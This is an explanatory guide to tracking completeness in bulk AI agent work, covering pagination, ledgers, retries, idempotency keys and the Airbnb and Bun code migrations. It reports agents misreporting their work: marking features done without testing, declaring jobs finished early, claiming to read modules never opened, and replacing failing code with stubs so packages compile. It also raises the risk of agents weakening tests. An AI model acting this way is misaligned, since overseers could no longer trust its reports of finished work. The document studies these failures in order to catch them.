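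The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Files for Download* offers the California county's complete ballot manifest beside its SHA-256 hash, a type of checksum, so that anyone can later check whether their copy is the same. A company can freeze its own list this way without publishing it, as long as it stores the checksum away from the list. The list's owner can still make corrections afterwards, but should add them as dated entries with reasons, so that the original remains available.

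### Page limits and cut-off output

Software often delivers a long list in pages. A program that stops after the first page gets an incomplete list, and there may be no error to report.

In *AGOL reader only read 2k out of approx 50k records*, markcoopersdc (2026), a user of a data-transfer tool, describes what looks like a similar failure. A daily job, with no AI agent involved, copied records from an Oracle database and ArcGIS Online, a mapping service, into another database. One day it read only 2,000 of roughly 50,000 ArcGIS records and logged no errors. The round number suggests a page limit, so the job may have fetched only one page of 25. But a limit alone doesn't explain why the job had worked before, and the thread doesn't establish the cause. The only reply came from a user whose similar job had also failed once without an error.

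The original poster wanted an automatic email if the job again failed to read everything. To detect that, the software would need an expected count. It could get the total from the service before fetching the records, or compare the number fetched with the previous day's. A fall from 50,000 to 2,000 overnight is reason enough to stop the job before it overwrites good data.

#### How an agent should follow the pages

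Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for exchanging messages with outside tools and data sources. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) calls it the universal standard for this. Under Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026), a server sends the first page of a long list with a marker called nextCursor. The client, the program on the agent's side, sends the marker back to get the next page and continues until a reply has no nextCursor.

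Suppose a server holds 130 documents and returns them in pages of 50, 50 and 30. The client must make three requests, and it can stop after the third only because that reply has no marker. A short page isn't enough reason to stop, because the server sets the page size and could return a page of 30 in the middle of the list.

The marker can also be an empty string (text with no characters), which the client must not treat as the end. Python and JavaScript both treat an empty string as "false", so a loop that continues "while there is a cursor" would stop early. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2025), the previous November's edition, lacked this warning, so programmers who followed it may have made this mistake.

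Some clients apparently load only the first page of a server's tool list. *MCP*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a server that offered 14 tools in pages of eight. The editor showed "8 tools enabled", and the agent could not use the other six. *[BUG] Apps SDK "list/tools*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the same behaviour in ChatGPT. Both are user reports, and either company may have fixed the fault since.

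Testing could easily miss such a bug. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python, the standard server returns everything in one page by default, so a client that reads only one page works until it connects to a server that returns more. The Ruby guide, Model Context Protocol's *Pagination*, warns that each call returns one page, "not the full collection".

#### When a tool returns the records

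These rules cover only four lists: the server's tools, its prompts, its resources (such as documents) and its resource templates. They do not cover the records that a tool returns. If an agent uses a tool to search customer records, the tool's developer decides how many records come back and whether the reply shows that there are more.

A long reply can also be cut off. CLI Agent Spec's *Output Size Unboundedness* points out that an MCP tool call can return a result of any size without stating its length. If the harness then shortens the result to save space in the context window, the agent can't compare the length it received with the length the tool sent. A folder listing that stops after 300 of 519 files may look complete.

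Glama's *Pagination, Streaming & Idempotency*, a developer's design note, recommends that a shortened reply include the total number of items and a flag showing that the reply is incomplete. If a tool provides neither, the harness can request one month of records at a time, instead of all 50,000 at once, and check that no month returns exactly the limit. It should also save the list straight to a file, so that the manifest does not depend on how much of the output fits into the model's context.

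### Items added or removed during the run

A list can change while the agent is fetching it. Suppose a server numbers 100 records by position and returns 50 at a time. The agent fetches records 1 to 50, then somebody deletes record 10. Every later record moves up one place, so the old record 51 is now in position 50. When the agent asks for positions 51 to 100, it receives the old records 52 to 100 and misses record 51, which still exists. If somebody had added a record near the top instead, the agent would have received one record twice.

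Servers can prevent this by using a marker that means "after record 50" instead of "from position 51". The Model Context Protocol recommends stable markers, which it calls cursors, but does not require them. In an example from its Ruby documentation, the marker after a page of 50 is "50", which looks like a position. That hardly matters for a list of tools, which seldom changes, but it would matter for a busy customer database. For such a source, it is better to export a snapshot (a copy of the whole list at one moment) or to fetch the list twice and investigate any differences.

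The list may already be out of date when the agent receives it. The July 2026 rules let a server specify how long a client may reuse a stored copy, and their example allows five minutes. A program that builds a manifest should request a fresh list and record when it did so.

The manifest should not change once the work has started, and the harness should compare it with a new list at the end. Suppose an agent has to update 500 customer records, listed at 09:00, and by 11:00 the database contains 503. Matching the identifiers shows that staff have added seven records and deleted four. The four deleted records go onto the exception list with the reason "deleted during the run", and the seven new ones go into a second manifest. If the agent added them to the original list as it worked, the total would keep changing and nobody could tell whether the job had finished.

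This comparison misses records that changed without being added or deleted. As with the contracts, a checksum or version number for each record would reveal them. The inclusion rule determines whether they need another update, so it should give a cut-off time.

### When nobody can list the items beforehand

If the task is to find every relevant paper on a subject, nobody can list the papers first, because that list is the result. But a manifest can still list the agent's searches. Three databases and 12 search phrases make 36 searches, each with its own pages of results. If those searches return 870 different papers, the 870 become the manifest for the next step, in which the agent has to accept or reject each one. Ordinary reconciliation can show that the agent skipped none of the 870, but not that the searches found every relevant paper.

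Two separate searches allow an estimate of how many papers both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in another. The formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated number of relevant papers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found, and m is the number that both found. Suppose one search finds 80 relevant papers and another finds 60, with 48 in common. Then N = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different papers, so about eight remain unseen.

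The 60 papers serve as a test of the other search, which found 48 of them, or 80 per cent. If the 80 papers it found in total are also 80 per cent of all the relevant papers, there are 100 relevant papers. Chance alone could move this estimate by about eight in either direction, so the searches might have missed anywhere from almost none to about 16 papers between them.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one is no more likely to be found by the second than a paper the first missed. Two runs of the same model break this assumption because they tend to choose similar search phrases, open the same well-known journals and overlook papers that use unusual terms. If the second run repeats the first exactly, both find the same 80 papers, the formula gives 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, and nothing appears to be missing.

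Even when runs differ by chance, the estimate can be too low. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are obscure. Each run of the model has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy paper and a 30 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average a run finds 45 easy papers and 15 obscure ones, a total of 60. The expected overlap between two runs is 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.3² = 45, so the formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the two runs find 75 papers, so the estimate implies that 5 are unseen when there are really 25. More runs of the same model would find some of the obscure papers, but never those that its search phrases always miss.

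It is better to use methods that are likely to fail in different ways. One agent could search by phrase while a librarian follows the references in papers already known to be relevant. Famous papers are easy to find by either method, so the estimate will probably still be too low. Searching different sets of papers makes the estimate too high. If one agent used only medical databases and the other only computing ones, they might have just 24 papers in common, and the formula would give 200.

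The company or researcher can also test a search with papers that experts already know. If the experts name ten relevant papers and the 870 candidates include only seven of them, the search needs more work before anyone estimates what is left. The experts should keep the ten papers from the agent until the search is over, because an agent that has seen them can look them up by title.

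## Resuming after retries and context resets: feature lists and saved workflows

An agent can have a complete manifest and still lose its place in it after a context reset, when it continues with an emptied or summarised working memory. A reset happens when the context window fills up, somebody restarts the program, or the harness hands the job to a new session.

Suppose an agent has finished 150 of the 240 contracts when the harness replaces the conversation with a summary: "Most of the contracts are done. A few had missing pages. Continue with the rest." The agent can't tell from this summary where to resume. If it starts at contract 141, it repeats ten contracts, and if it starts at 161, it leaves out ten. It also can't tell whether it skipped the contracts with missing pages or guessed their dates. If the harness keeps a ledger with one row per contract, the agent can look up both.

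An agent can also lose its instructions. In its June 2026 post on workflows, Anthropic uses the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual loss of its original objective, especially after repeated summaries. Suppose the user asked for the date in each contract's latest amendment, and the third summary omits that instruction. The agent may then process every remaining contract but report the wrong dates. The harness can prevent this by storing the instruction in a file and supplying it with each contract.

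Prose is still useful for information that doesn't fit into a row, such as a note that one supplier puts its renewal dates in an appendix. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a structured format such as JSON for the status of each item and ordinary text for notes.

### A list of over 200 features, all marked as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes having Claude build a copy of the company's chat website over many sessions. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, failed to build a professional-quality site when given only a one-line request and automatic summaries. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so it had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that several features existed, and declare the job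 done.

That second mistake is easy to make without a manifest, because an agent can find existing features in the code but not the ones that still need to be built.

Anthropic therefore gave the first session its own prompt, and that session expanded the request into a file of over 200 features. One sample entry contains a requirement that the "new chat" button start a fresh conversation, five steps for checking this, and a "passes" field set to false. Every feature was initially marked as failing. This default is safe because if a later session finishes a feature without updating the file, the worst result is that another session checks it again.

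The first session also wrote a script that starts the website, began a file of progress notes, and saved the first version of the code in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. Each later session then followed a routine:

1. Read the notes and the Git history.
2. Choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Start the website and run a basic test, in case the previous session left it broken.
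4. Build that one feature and test it in a browser.
5. Save the code in Git, update the notes and mark the feature as passing.

#### Why the sessions could edit only one field

Anthropic chose JSON for the list after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite or improperly change a JSON file than a Markdown one. In the prompt for each session, Anthropic told the model to change only the "passes" field and said that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

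Without such a rule, a session with 180 of 200 features passing could complete the list by deleting the other 20. Checking the count against the original 200 would catch the deletion, but not a change from "the message is still there after a reload" to "the message appears", which is easier to satisfy. A checksum of all the fields except "passes" would catch both changes.

The rule was only an instruction, though. Prabaker and Wilson, two Anthropic employees, acknowledge in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026) that JSON does not itself prevent destructive edits. A stricter harness would keep the list where the agent can't write to it and accept only an identifier and a new status from it.

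Even an intact list records only what the agent claims. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It might run small tests on the code and miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Claude did much better when it had a tool for operating the site in a browser and was told to test as a person would. But it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

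The post gives no success rates with and without the list. It also describes several changes made together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the list rather than the notes, the browser tests or the limit of one feature per session. The list also differs from an input manifest because the model generated it from a short request. If the model left out a feature, no session would build it, and there was no independent record to check the list against.

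### What Anthropic changed for newer models

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), a later post by Anthropic, describes another reason for stopping early. Some models start wrapping up their work as they near what they take to be the limit of their context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was so strong that summarising the conversation, or "compaction", did not solve it. Anthropic's harness had to use a "context reset", which empties the window and starts a fresh agent with a hand-over file. Resets took extra time and tokens, and they worked only if the hand-over file contained everything the next agent needed.

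Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Anthropic stopped clearing the context window and ran the whole build in one session, with automatic summaries. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also stopped giving the builder agent one feature at a time. A separate agent that had tested the application after every feature now tested it at the end.

The two accounts differ on the timing. According to Prabaker and Wilson, Opus 4.5 still had context anxiety and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, like the post, identifies Sonnet 4.5 as the affected model, so the speakers probably misremembered. Anyone building a harness is safer testing the model on the actual job than relying on either account.

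These changes are weak evidence against keeping a ledger for a bulk task. Anthropic was building a single application, where a model that remembers the whole design can make better decisions. Prabaker and Wilson add that the first session's list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to follow mistaken design decisions. A list of 240 contracts contains no design decisions, and every contract still has to be processed even if the agent changes its approach. A stronger model doesn't reliably cover every item either. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than both of these models, claimed to have read 221 modules after opening 175.

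Anthropic's current advice is also more cautious than the post suggests. Its prompting guide still recommends a structured status file and says that starting a new context window is sometimes better than summarizing the old one, because recent models are good at working out where a job stands from files.

### Workflows that keep the loop out of the model's hands

A feature list helps only if each session reads it and continues the work. The "dynamic workflows" that Anthropic added to Claude Code in May 2026 give that job to a program. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a script for the task, and the script starts the subagents, decides what runs next and holds their results. Only the final answer enters the main agent's context. Anthropic says a rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used workflows.

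Workflows are partly a response to "agentic laziness", Anthropic's term for stopping early and declaring the job done. Unlike context anxiety, it can happen when the agent is far from the limit of its context window, as when Claude Fable 5 skipped files. In a workflow, a subagent that receives only item 36 can't decide that 35 items are enough, and the script moves on to item 37 regardless. The subagent can still process item 36 carelessly.

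#### A sample script that drops its failures

Anthropic's documentation includes a short sample script that checks a website's code for missing access controls. An agent lists the files, and the script runs one subagent on each. A subagent that fails permanently produces an empty result, and the last line of the script removes empty results and returns the rest. If 9 out of 240 audits failed, the script would return 231 results without indicating which files were missing.

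The script can't open a folder, so its list has to come from an agent or from the user. Having the user supply the list as an input to the workflow is safer. The script should also keep each file's path beside its result and return the failed paths as an exception list. Similarly, the report from Anthropic's built-in research workflow lists a claim as unverified if the checking agents can't verify it, for instance because of a technical error.

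A workflow script can pass up to 4,096 items to the function that runs subagents over a list. The software rejects longer lists because Anthropic recognises that a silent limit would drop part of the work. A run can also use only 1,000 agents in total. With one agent per contract, a list of 1,500 contracts would pass the first limit but exceed the second, so the user should split it into two manifests.

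#### What Claude Code saves, and when a run can resume

Anthropic's documentation describes workflows in one place as "resumable in the same session", while the June post says that they pick up where they left off even after the user quits the terminal. These statements are compatible, because a user who quits can reopen the same session later. The documentation gives these rules:

| What the user does | What happens to the run |
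|---|---|
| Stops the run, stays in the session and asks for a relaunch | Finished agents return their saved results |
| Moves the session to the background | The run continues there, using the saved results |
| Quits, reopens the session with "claude --resume" and asks for a relaunch | Finished agents return their saved results |
| Quits and starts a new session | The workflow starts over |
| Reopens a cloud session after its machine has gone, and asks for a relaunch | Finished agents return their saved results |
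| Asks for a relaunch when the saved results are missing | The relaunch fails with the error "nothing to resume" |

The error in the last row is useful, because starting over without warning could repeat hundreds of actions.

A relaunch may repeat work done before the run stopped. Claude Code reuses an agent's result only if the agent finished, so one that was halfway through a contract starts that contract again. A failure also affects the agents started after the one that failed. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a relaunch reuses A's result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. With 240 contracts and one agent for each, a relaunch after a failure at contract 17 reuses 16 results and runs 224 agents, up to 223 of which may already have finished.

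This happens because Claude Code replays the run in the order in which the agents started, instead of looking up each contract by its identifier. To keep the replay consistent, Claude Code prevents the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.305, finished agents could sometimes run again even when nothing had failed and nobody had edited the script.

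For contracts, the extra runs mostly waste money, but they could do harm if each agent sent a payment. The user can avoid the extra runs by starting a new run with only contract 17 as input.

An agent can also repeat work without a relaunch. If its output stops arriving for long enough, Claude Code restarts it automatically, up to five times. The new attempt gets the same prompt but no record of what the previous one did, and any changes to files remain. If the instruction is "add a copyright line to this file" and the agent stalls after adding it, the second attempt may add another. The instruction "make sure the file has exactly one copyright line" avoids this because it is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether an agent carries it out once or several times.

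### A ledger with five states

A ledger that supports resuming has to distinguish items nobody has started from items that a worker (any agent or program that processes items) may have half finished. Five states are enough for most bulk tasks.

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | No worker has the item | In progress, excluded |
| In progress | A worker has claimed the item, and the outcome is not yet known | Done, failed, pending |
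| Done | The output exists, and the ledger says where it is | None |
| Failed | The attempt ended, and the harness knows that it had no effect | Pending, excluded |
| Excluded | Somebody has ruled the item out and given a reason | None |

Every item has exactly one state at any time, so this equation must always hold:

pending + in progress + done + failed + excluded = number of items in the manifest

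Suppose a shop has a list of 500 refunds to pay, numbered 1 to 500, and excludes two because the customers withdrew their claims. A single worker goes through the rest in order, and the process stops while it is handling refund 312.

| Moment | Pending | In progress | Done | Failed | Excluded | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 498 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 500 |
| When the process stops | 188 | 1 | 305 | 4 | 2 | 500 |
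| After the rest succeed | 0 | 0 | 494 | 4 | 2 | 500 |

The harness should calculate these figures from the rows. In the sample status file from Anthropic's prompting guide, the model keeps the totals as separate entries (200 tests, with 150 passing, 25 failing and 25 not started). The figures add up, but the model could mark another test as passing without updating the total, or change the total without updating the test. The harness should also require every identifier to appear exactly once.

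The equation shows that the ledger has lost no items, but not that their states are correct. In the second row of the table, the sum is 500 whether or not the customer has received refund 312.

#### Claims that expire

If several workers share the ledger, each has to claim an item before starting it. The database should change the item from "pending" to "in progress" only if it is still pending at that moment. Otherwise two workers could both see that refund 312 is pending and both pay it.

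A claim also needs an expiry time, because a worker that crashes can't release it. Suppose a worker claims an item at 10:00 for five minutes and crashes at 10:01. At 10:05 the claim expires and another worker can take over. Without an expiry time, the item would stay "in progress" forever, and the job would never finish even though the sum would still be correct.

The harness can't easily distinguish a dead worker from a slow one, though. If the first worker is only waiting for a reply, it may resume at 10:06 while the second is doing the same item. Workers can reduce this risk by renewing their claims while they are active. The ledger can also number the claims and reject a result that arrives under an old number. This protects the ledger but doesn't stop the slow worker from paying a refund. Claude Code is stricter when a user stops a workflow, and won't relaunch it until all the old agents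 have exited.

#### Storing the output before marking the item as done

When a worker finishes a contract, it has to save the renewal date and mark the contract as done in the ledger. If it marks the contract first and crashes before saving the date, the next session will skip that contract, and the missing date can only be found by comparing the ledger with the output. If it saves the date first and crashes before marking the contract, the contract stays "in progress" and another worker will read it again, which costs a few cents.

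Saving the result first is therefore better, provided that a second save replaces the first. The worker can ensure this by writing each result to a file named after its contract. If the results and the ledger are in the same database, the worker can instead save both changes in one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

### Refund 312

The shop can't put its payment system and its ledger into one transaction, because another company runs the payment system. The worker therefore handles each refund in separate steps:

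1. Mark the refund as "in progress".
2. Ask the payment system to pay the customer.
3. Receive the confirmation and save it.
4. Mark the refund as "done".

The process stops after the second step. The customer has received £40 for refund 312, but the refund is still marked "in progress" in the ledger. If the harness treats every unfinished refund as pending when it restarts, it pays the customer another £40.

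The final ledger would look correct, with 494 refunds done, 4 failed and 2 excluded. The mistake would appear only in the payment system's records, which would contain 495 payments, two of them for refund 312. The shop should compare the ledger with those records anyway, but it would find the duplicate only after the customer had received the extra money.

Marking the refund as "done" before paying doesn't help, because if the process stopped between those two steps, the harness would skip refund 312 and the customer would get nothing. In either order, a crash between the two steps leaves the ledger wrong.

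Restoring a checkpoint, a saved state from which interrupted work can resume, can make the problem worse. When Claude leaves a feature half built, a later session can remove the unfinished code by using Git to go back to the last working version, but restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse payments already made. If the harness saved its ledger after every 50 refunds and went back to the copy made after number 300, it could pay up to 12 customers twice.

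#### An idempotency key

An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can detect a repeat. The harness might label this request "october-refunds-0312". The payment system pays £40 and stores the label with the result. After the crash, the harness sends the same request and label again. The payment system finds the label, pays nothing, and returns the original confirmation. The harness saves it and marks refund 312 as done. If the first request never arrived, the payment system doesn't find the label and pays the refund. The harness can therefore resend the request without checking whether the refund was already paid.

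This works only if every attempt uses the same key. A program gets no protection if it generates a random key for each attempt, or if its key includes the date and it resumes the next morning. The harness, rather than the model, should take the key from the manifest and attach it to the request, because a model that has lost its earlier context might invent a new key for a refund it has already paid.

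The key should identify the refund rather than the customer, because a customer may be owed two refunds of £40. The shop also has to find out how long the payment system stores keys. If the system deletes them after a day and the harness resumes after a weekend, it will treat the second request as new. The key doesn't check the amount either, so if the agent misread £40 as £400, the payment system would still pay £400.

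#### Asking the payment system

If the payment system doesn't support keys, the harness can search the system's records for a payment with the reference "refund 312" before trying again. If it finds one for the right amount, it saves the details and marks the refund as done. Otherwise, it sends the payment.

This works only if the worker included the reference in the original request. Searching by customer and amount instead could find the other £40 refund and leave refund 312 unpaid. The search can also miss a first request that is still waiting in a queue, in which case the harness sends a second request and both go through. The harness should wait to retry until the payment system can confirm that no earlier request is outstanding.

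Even without a crash, the worker won't know whether a refund was paid if the payment system takes too long to answer. The worker should leave that refund as "in progress". If it recorded the refund as "failed", the harness might later retry it along with the four that the payment system really rejected, and pay it twice.

Some systems offer neither keys nor a reliable search. The refund then goes onto the exception list with the reason "payment may have been sent", and a person checks the bank statement. This doesn't take long if the ledger is accurate and each worker handles one refund at a time, because a crash then leaves at most one refund in doubt per worker. Without the "in progress" state, the shop would have to check all 189 refunds that the ledger did not list as done, failed or excluded.

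## Two code migrations that tracked every file

Refund 312 is clearly done once the customer has the money, but the conversion of a program file might be called "done" when the agent has written the new version, when that version compiles, or when its tests pass. Airbnb and the makers of Bun each used language models to convert every file in a known set, but they ended up with different evidence that the results were right.

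### Airbnb's 3,500 test files

Airbnb builds its web pages from components such as buttons and search boxes, and tests each component with a file of small programs. In 2020 it adopted React Testing Library for new tests, but thousands of older files still used another tool, Enzyme. Deleting those files would have left parts of the website's code untested. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how the company converted nearly 3,500 of the old files in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half by hand.

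Ordinary software moved each file through a fixed sequence. The model first rewrote the tests for the new library. The tests then had to pass in Jest, the program that runs them. The software, not the model, marked the file complete once it had also passed a style checker (ESLint) and the TypeScript compiler (tsc). If a check failed, the software sent the model the errors and the latest version of the file, and tried again until the check passed or the file reached a limit on attempts.

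Most files of simple or medium complexity passed within 10 attempts. Covey-Brandt found that retrying helped more than refining the prompt's wording, and InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* (2025) also highlights this lesson. For harder files, adding as many as 50 related files to the prompt helped, which brought it to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens.

| Phase | Time | Files complete at the end | Files left |
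|---|---|---|---|
| First bulk run | 4 hours | 75% | Nearly 900 |
| Repeated runs with better prompts and scripts | 4 days | 97% | Just under 100 |
| Repairs by hand | Another week | All | None |

After the first run, the engineers needed to know where the 900 files were stuck, so they had the software write a status comment into each file. In the published sample, the rewriting is done, 8 of the file's 10 tests pass, 2 fail, and the style and compiler checks are still pending. With a record of each file's status, an engineer could rerun every file that was stuck at one step, study 5 to 10 with the same problem, change the prompt or script, test the change on those few and then rerun the rest. By the end of the four days, many of the remaining files had been through 50 to 100 attempts. The engineers finished them by hand, starting from the model's failed versions.

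If a ledger is stored inside the files, losing a file also loses its record, so somebody has to keep a separate list of the files. The post gives only rounded figures, so a reader can't reconcile them exactly. For example, three per cent of 3,500 is 105, which is slightly more than "just under 100".

The comment also takes its total from the new version of the file. If the model deleted the two failing tests in the sample, the next comment would show 8 tests, 8 passes and a success rate of 100 per cent. The software would need a list of the original tests to catch this.

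Covey-Brandt writes that Airbnb preserved the intent of the original tests and its overall code coverage, the share of the website's code that runs during testing. He gives no coverage figures and doesn't explain how anyone checked the intent. Code coverage alone would not show that the intent was preserved, because a test can run code without checking the result. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a closer check of converted Python tests. The researchers put each converted test back into its original project, ran it and compared the code coverage with the original's. They also compared elements such as assertions, the statements that check a result, with those in the developers' own conversions.

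Retries make such checks more important. A loop that stops when the tests pass will accept a weakened test as well as a repaired one. The post doesn't suggest that this happened at Airbnb, but it also doesn't mention anyone rereading a sample of the completed files.

### A Rust file for each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026) discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic therefore benefits if his account impresses readers.

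Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a programming language in which the programmer must release memory the program no longer needs. Memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects a large share of these mistakes, so Sumner had Claude translate all 1,448 Zig files, 535,496 lines excluding comments, into Rust. He wanted a mechanical translation that changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible.

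Over 11 days Sumner ran about 50 dynamic workflows, whose scripts keep the results of finished agents. He first worked out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers had their own context windows, did not see the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner expected an agent to favour its own code, as a human programmer might.

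About two minutes into the full run, a problem appeared that the trial had not revealed. Many agents were working in the same folder, which they managed with Git. One agent ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another ran the command that brings them back, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. An agent could write a file and report it as done, only for another agent's command to remove it. Sumner doesn't say how much work was lost, if any.

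Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk. Sumner told the agents to use Git only to commit specific files, and later divided the agents among four copies, with 16 in each. The Git rule was only an instruction, like the rule that protected Anthropic's feature list. Sumner does not report a final comparison of the committed files with the list of 1,448.

At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two reviewers checked every line. When the translation was finished, Sumner writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet," although a ledger of files would have shown the job as 100 per cent complete.

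### 16,000 compiler errors and 972 failing test files

The next list of work came from the Rust compiler. Sumner wanted to divide the code into about 100 packages, and untangling the circular dependencies between them revealed about 16,000 errors. For each package, a workflow ran the compiler once, grouped the errors by file and gave them to agents to fix, again with two reviewers. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents did this between midnight and 11:30 in the morning. (One of the newsletter's headings gives the number as 1,600, but the text below it has 16,000.)

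A list of errors is less stable than an input manifest, because fixing one error can let the compiler find others. The number of errors can also fall without the code being properly fixed. Claude took the instruction to get every package to compile as permission to replace functions that had errors with stubs that didn't do the real work. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

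Stubs are hard to find by counting files, since every file still exists. A translated file can also be left out of the build without causing an error, because Rust's compiler reads a source file only if other code in the project refers to it. Comparing the list of files the compiler read with the list of translated files would reveal the omission.

Once Bun compiled, the agents worked through its tests. These are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, considers this crucial to the project because it let the agents check the new version against the behaviour of the old one.

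Two days after the first full test run on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later. Partway through, a discussion thread titled *Bun's experimental Rust rewrite hits 99.8% test compatibility on Linux x64 glibc* had drawn hundreds of votes. The 99.8 per cent figure was for one platform, and if it refers to individual tests, the remaining 0.2 per cent would be about 120 tests. On 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms in the same build, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code.

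Windows passed its full set of tests on 11 May but failed again in later builds. Unlike a completed refund, which stays paid, a test that has passed can fail later, because a repair in one part of a program can break another. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the code that was tested. Airbnb had less of this problem because its test files were largely independent of one another.

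### What "done" meant in each project

| Meaning of "done" | Airbnb | Bun | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| File written | The model has rewritten the tests for the new library | An agent has written the Rust file and two others have reviewed it | The code may not run at all |
| File compiles | tsc accepts the file, after its tests have passed | The compiler accepts the package that contains the file | Functions may be stubs or behave differently |
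| Tests pass | Every test in the file passes | The whole test suite passes on six platforms | The tests may miss a fault, or some may not have run |

Airbnb's figure of 97 per cent was the share of files that had passed every check. Bun's source files could not be judged individually in this way, because a single test, such as one for the package installer, runs code from many files. Bun's file list showed how much of the translation was finished. The compiler and the tests provided the evidence that the translation was correct, and most of that evidence applied to Bun as a whole.

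Airbnb's tests were also weaker evidence than Bun's, because the model was rewriting the tests. Bun's tests existed before the port, and the agents were supposed to change the program until it passed them.

Even then, the tests have to run the converted code, because a test that doesn't would usually pass whatever the model wrote. *MigrateLib* (2025), a study of Python programs moving from one software library to another, looked for tests that ran the lines the migration had changed. Only 27 migrations had such a test, and in 25 of those at least one passed on the human developers' version. The study then counted the model's version as correct only if it passed every test that the developers' version had passed.

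### Counting the tests that ran

A run with no failures may have run very few tests. Sumner's chart of Bun's test runs distinguishes builds in which every part passed (bright green) from those that had no failures but stopped early (dimmer green). On Linux, Bun's servers split the tests into 60 parts, so somebody also has to confirm all 60 reported a result.

Sumner writes that before merging he checked by hand that the tests were running. He reports "0 tests skipped or deleted" and gives these totals for three of the six platforms. Each expect() call compares one result with its expected value.

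| Platform | Test files | Tests | expect() calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 (Linux) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

The test run on Windows included one file fewer than the run on Debian, but 3,287 fewer tests and 27 per cent fewer comparisons. This may be harmless, since some tests apply to only one operating system and a comparison inside a loop can count thousands of times. But someone who counted only the test files would have missed almost all of the difference.

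The post doesn't give the same totals for the last Zig version, so readers can't use them to confirm that the port runs all the old tests. Suppose the old version ran 60,000 tests on one platform, and after the port 59,990 tests pass and none fail. If 20 of the passing tests are new, only 59,970 old tests have passed and 30 are unaccounted for. Matching tests by platform, file and name would identify those 30, which the agents might have skipped, deleted or renamed.

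#### Did the agents change the tests?

After looking at the changes, Hacker News user xiphias2 complained that tests were being altered so that the port would pass them. The Dutch trade site Techzine reported the same criticism in *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, along with claims that users were finding faults that weren't in the Zig version.

Sumner, who posts on the forum as Jarred, called the accusation false. According to his breakdown, the port deleted no test files, and no existing test was skipped or lost an assertion. It changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines, mostly new tests, and removing 141. Five of the new tests were marked to be skipped or completed later, to record known bugs in the port. The later claim of "0 tests skipped" is therefore accurate only for tests that existed before the port.

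At least one existing test was changed to suit the new code. It checks that Bun reports an error when a file contains too many nested levels. The Rust version uses less memory per level and read 25,000 levels without an error, so the test now uses 200,000. The change seems sensible, but it would not show up in a count of tests or a comparison of their names, and a person has to judge whether it is justified. Another commenter objected to a short pause added to a test, but others replied that it seemed only to restore one that an earlier commit had removed.

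xiphias2 welcomed Sumner's answer, but would have preferred the test changes in a separate submission that people could review more easily. Two other commenters could not get GitHub, the website that hosts Bun's code, to display the changes at all. The port added about a million lines, but a reviewer who wanted to know whether it had weakened existing tests could start with the 141 removed ones.

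*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of the first stable Rust release, gives more useful totals for a different set of tests, taken from Node.js, an older program that Bun is meant to replace. Bun now passes 1,517 more of these tests than before. That increase is hard to interpret on its own, but the announcement also gives the total for each module. Bun passes 403 of 415 tests for web connections and only 22 of 110 for the inspector, a debugging tool.

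### Faults that passed every check

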